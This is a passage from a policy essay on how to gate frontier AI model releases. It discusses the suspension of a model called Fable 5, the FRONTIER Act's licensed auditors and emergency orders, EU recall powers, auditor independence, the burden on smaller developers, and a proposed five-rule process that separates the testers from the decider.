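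That argument supports a pause of a few days to test the jailbreak, but not an 18-day pause without a public explanation. Sexton objects that no systematic evaluation had found Fable 5 riskier than other models, and that the administration didn't say what had changed when it lifted the restrictions. Sexton also argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities but drew a very different response. The government had already fallen out with Anthropic over military uses of its models, so the order could look like punishment.

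The comparison with GPT-5.5 is weaker than it sounds, because Sexton's source compares the two models as coding agents, which is little evidence of how well their safeguards resist attack. Sexton is also arguing for mandatory vetting, and the case suits that argument. But the complaint about procedure doesn't depend on the comparison. If an order is issued without a stated reason, the developer doesn't know what to fix and the public can't tell whether the decision was about safety or politics.

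The suspension may also weaken the voluntary scheme. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider the suspension's effect on companies' compliance. A developer that has seen the government shut down a rival's model may hesitate to show officials its own model a month early.

### The FRONTIER Act's auditors

No independent evaluator held back GPT-6.1 Astra or Fable 5. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give outside auditors a formal role in deciding whether to hold back a release. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July.

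The bill would require the largest developers to hire an Independent Verification Organization (IVO), a private auditor licensed by the Department of Commerce. The IVO could see unredacted records, question staff and inspect systems. It would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit the findings first. If it found that an earlier reassurance no longer held, it would have to report that within seven days.

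Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO couldn't stop a release on its own. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who may issue an emergency order (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

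| Step | Limit in the bill |
|---|---|
| The IVO refers an imminent risk to the Secretary | 72 hours after it reaches that conclusion |
| The Secretary issues a provisional order | Lapses within 45 days |
| The developer asks for a hearing | Within 10 days of receiving the order |
| The Secretary holds the hearing and decides | Within 30 days of the request |
| The Secretary issues a final order | Lapses after 90 days, but can be renewed with a new written finding |
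| The developer asks the Secretary to lift an order | Answer within 14 days |
| Somebody violates an order | Fine of up to $10 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison if wilful |

An order can cover development and internal use as well as release. It can also restrict only one group of users or one function, so it suits conditions like those in the sample verdict.

Under this bill, Anthropic would have received a written basis for the Fable 5 order and the criteria for lifting it, but it wouldn't necessarily have got its model back sooner. A provisional order can last up to 45 days, more than twice the length of the suspension, and during that time courts can review it only on constitutional grounds. The Secretary also appoints the officer who hears the developer's objection.

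The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would limit improvised orders, but officials might get around it by citing a smaller danger or a different reason, such as trade policy.

For a release gate, the more important gap, which Sexton also criticizes, is that a developer needs no one's approval to launch a model. The developer must publish a report on the model by the time it launches. Suppose a known attack works on 60% of biology requests. The model fails clause 3 of the sample bar, but the IVO may reasonably doubt that a catastrophe is imminent. If so, the IVO has no duty to make a 72-hour referral, and the Secretary has no grounds for an emergency order.

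The government could still fine a developer up to $1 million a day for breaking its own published safety framework. Regulations might also require the developer to correct faults that an IVO finds. But the bill's overall standard is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and no tester can determine in ten days whether a model meets it. IVOs would have to turn this standard into measurable conditions. They could do so when they apply for a licence, because the bill requires every applicant to submit its proposed benchmarks and methods.

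In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Suhas Subramanyam, who supports the bill, wanted the committee to take it up that month and add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face incident, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). If the committee approved it, the bill would still need to reach the House floor. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had done so by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

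Even if Congress passed the bill, the first required audit engagement might not come until 18 months or more after enactment. The Department of Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have up to a year after the first suitable licence to hire an IVO. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers' safety disclosures, outside audits and incident reports, so states could not add stronger requirements in those areas if the federal gate were weak.

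### The EU's power to recall

The European Commission's powers under the AI Act to demand access to a model or recall it are already in force, so it doesn't need a new law or developers' voluntary cooperation.

The Act doesn't require developers of general-purpose models to get approval for each launch, so the Commission's powers are more useful for enforcing a verdict than for reaching one before launch. If a developer ignored an expiry date, the Commission could take its hosted model off the European market. The threat of a recall also gives a company a reason to postpone a doubtful launch. If a model's weights are downloadable, a recall could only stop the developer from distributing more copies.

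### Auditors who depend on the developer

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose and pay their IVOs. Only a few companies are large enough to need one, so each client would be very valuable. If six companies qualify and three IVOs share them equally, each IVO would know, without any threat from a developer, that losing one client would halve its income.

Supporters expect licensing to keep auditors honest. Fathom, an organisation that backs the bill, praises it for licensing competing auditors and letting the government revoke a licence when an auditor's work fails in practice. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, adds that auditors can update their methods as the science changes, which would be harder if Congress wrote technical standards into law.

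The argument about flexibility is sound, but competition can also favour the least strict auditor. Revoking a licence after a failure is a weak deterrent because catastrophes are rare. Suppose a careless auditor approves five models, each with a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The auditor has about a 78% chance (0.99²⁵) of getting through five years without one. The bill would also protect IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes unless someone proved wilful misconduct, so a careless auditor would face little legal risk.

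A better safeguard in the bill is the government's power to order an extra assessment to reproduce an auditor's findings. If officials did this for a random sample of approvals, they could catch careless work before anyone was hurt. The bill also requires a separate annual audit of whether developers follow their own frameworks, and it forbids payment for that audit that depends on the result. It should extend this rule to IVOs, whose conflict rules it leaves to later regulations.

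The rules for a gate could go further and take the choice of auditor away from the developer. All covered companies would pay into a common fund, and a public body would assign each auditor for a fixed term of, say, three years. An auditor that recommended a hold would still keep its fee and its client.

In November, OpenAI brought in Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, an AI research company, to work as evaluators inside the company under protocols that cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Evaluators in this position can notice things that a visitor with a ten-day account would miss. But they depend on their host for access, and months of working beside its staff may make them more sympathetic to the company. They are useful sources of evidence for a gate if they can report directly to whoever decides, but they shouldn't make the decision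 themselves.

### One agency that sets and applies the standard

A government evaluator doesn't need the developer's money, but outsiders may be unable to check its work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the executive order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it. The benchmark is classified, so outside experts can't catch errors. The order also gives no public criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who receive powerful models early.

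The Federation wants federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's security centre and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models, and government agencies to make the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and experience in cybersecurity, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies. The government already relies on outside assessors when deciding whether to approve cloud services. The Federation also wants the standards agency NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners.

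This would add some time, though less than building new institutions would. It would also help guard against technical errors and developers' influence. It would protect less against political pressure, because the centres work under contract to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, so a centre that contradicted the NSA would be contradicting part of its main customer. Publishing the assessors' conclusions, with the secret details removed, would make it harder for officials to ignore an inconvenient one.

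### Smaller developers

Any gate costs money, and large companies can afford it more easily than small ones. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by giving larger developers more duties.

| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any, with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
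| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows it |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire an IVO |

Rep. Jay Obernolte's office argues that these thresholds let smaller innovators build new technology instead of dealing with federal red tape. This is broadly true of the audits but less true of the fines, which have the same maximum for every company. A company that just qualifies as large spends about $900,000 a day on AI, so a fine of $1 million a day would more than double its costs. The same fine would add only about 11% to the costs of a company that just qualifies as very large.

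The thresholds also leave some dangerous models outside the bill, because compute is a crude guide to danger, just as it is for choosing a tier. Training keeps getting more efficient, yet the bill only lets officials raise the thresholds. A fairer and safer rule for small companies would keep the same minimum bar for every dangerous model and pay for their tests from the common fund.

### The case against a mandatory gate

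Many people oppose a mandatory gate, and one of their good arguments is that reviews could take too long. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and planned to launch GPT-6.1 in October. A 90-day review of the first model would still have been running when the second was ready. Sexton concedes that agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. During such delays, the people who defend hospitals and banks would lack the best tools.

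A ten-day test window is much easier to fit between releases, but only if evaluators are free to start. If a model first waits 20 working days in a queue, the objection that testing is hard to fit between releases still mostly holds. A mandatory gate therefore shouldn't begin until there are enough evaluators to run it.

Opponents also worry about regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to their own advantage. In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside frontier companies and let the government block risky training. It would also impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

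Sacks has a point, since Anthropic already does much of this work and a new competitor would have to start from scratch. Size thresholds reduce that advantage, but leading companies can still influence the tests because they employ many of the people who understand them. That is a reason to have independent specialists set the standard for passing and to publish who advised them. The companies' influence doesn't show that the tests are useless, and Amodei's plan would restrict Anthropic too.

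A gate also can't stop foreign developers from publishing weights online, where Americans can download them within minutes. GLM-5.2 was only four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber tests, so holding back a closed model might keep a new hacking ability from most criminals for only about that long. Network defenders could use those months to fix their software, but lawmakers should weigh this temporary benefit against the drawbacks of delay.

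The most worrying objection is that a government might use a gate against companies it dislikes. The Fable 5 order makes this easy to imagine, but the government issued it without any mandatory gate, so refusing to create one wouldn't take the power away. A law that gave officials wide discretion and no deadline would be worse than no law, but Congress could limit the power by requiring a written reason for each hold and a quick appeal to someone outside the department that issued it.

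### Separating the testers from the decider

For the sample gate, separating the tests from the decision seems best. It needs five rules:

1. The developer may hold its own model at any time and for any reason, but may not release it without a verdict.
2. A public body assigns the evaluators and pays them from the common fund. They send their findings to the decider and the developer at the same moment.
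3. Independent specialists write the bar and publish it before testing. If a test must stay secret, a second team with security clearance checks it.
4. A named official applies the written verdict rules within two working days. The official may depart from them in either direction, but only by publishing a reason.
5. The developer can appeal a hold to a panel outside the official's department, which answers within ten working days. The hold stays in force until then.

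The second rule protects an evaluator that finds a problem, and the fourth deters officials from suppressing one. Together, the rules add two working days to a ten-day test, or add 12 if the developer appeals.

Suppose that, a week after the sample model's launch, a rival's chief executive phones a minister about a new biology jailbreak, and the minister asks the official to suspend the model. Under these rules, the official has to name a clause, so the evaluators run the jailbreak on the same 72 requests, and people reread the answers. They finish in two days. If the jailbreak works on 50 requests, or 69%, the model fails clause 3, and the official suspends detailed biology answers while the developer fixes it. If it works on 20, or 28%, the model still meets the clause, and the official tells the minister so in writing.

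A developer could try this without a law by writing the five rules into its own safety framework, with its board's safety committee in place of the official and an outside panel to hear appeals. This would be weaker than a legal gate because the company could later remove the rules. But if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, large developers would have to follow their published frameworks, and a company that released a model in breach of its own gate could face a fine of up to $1 million a day.
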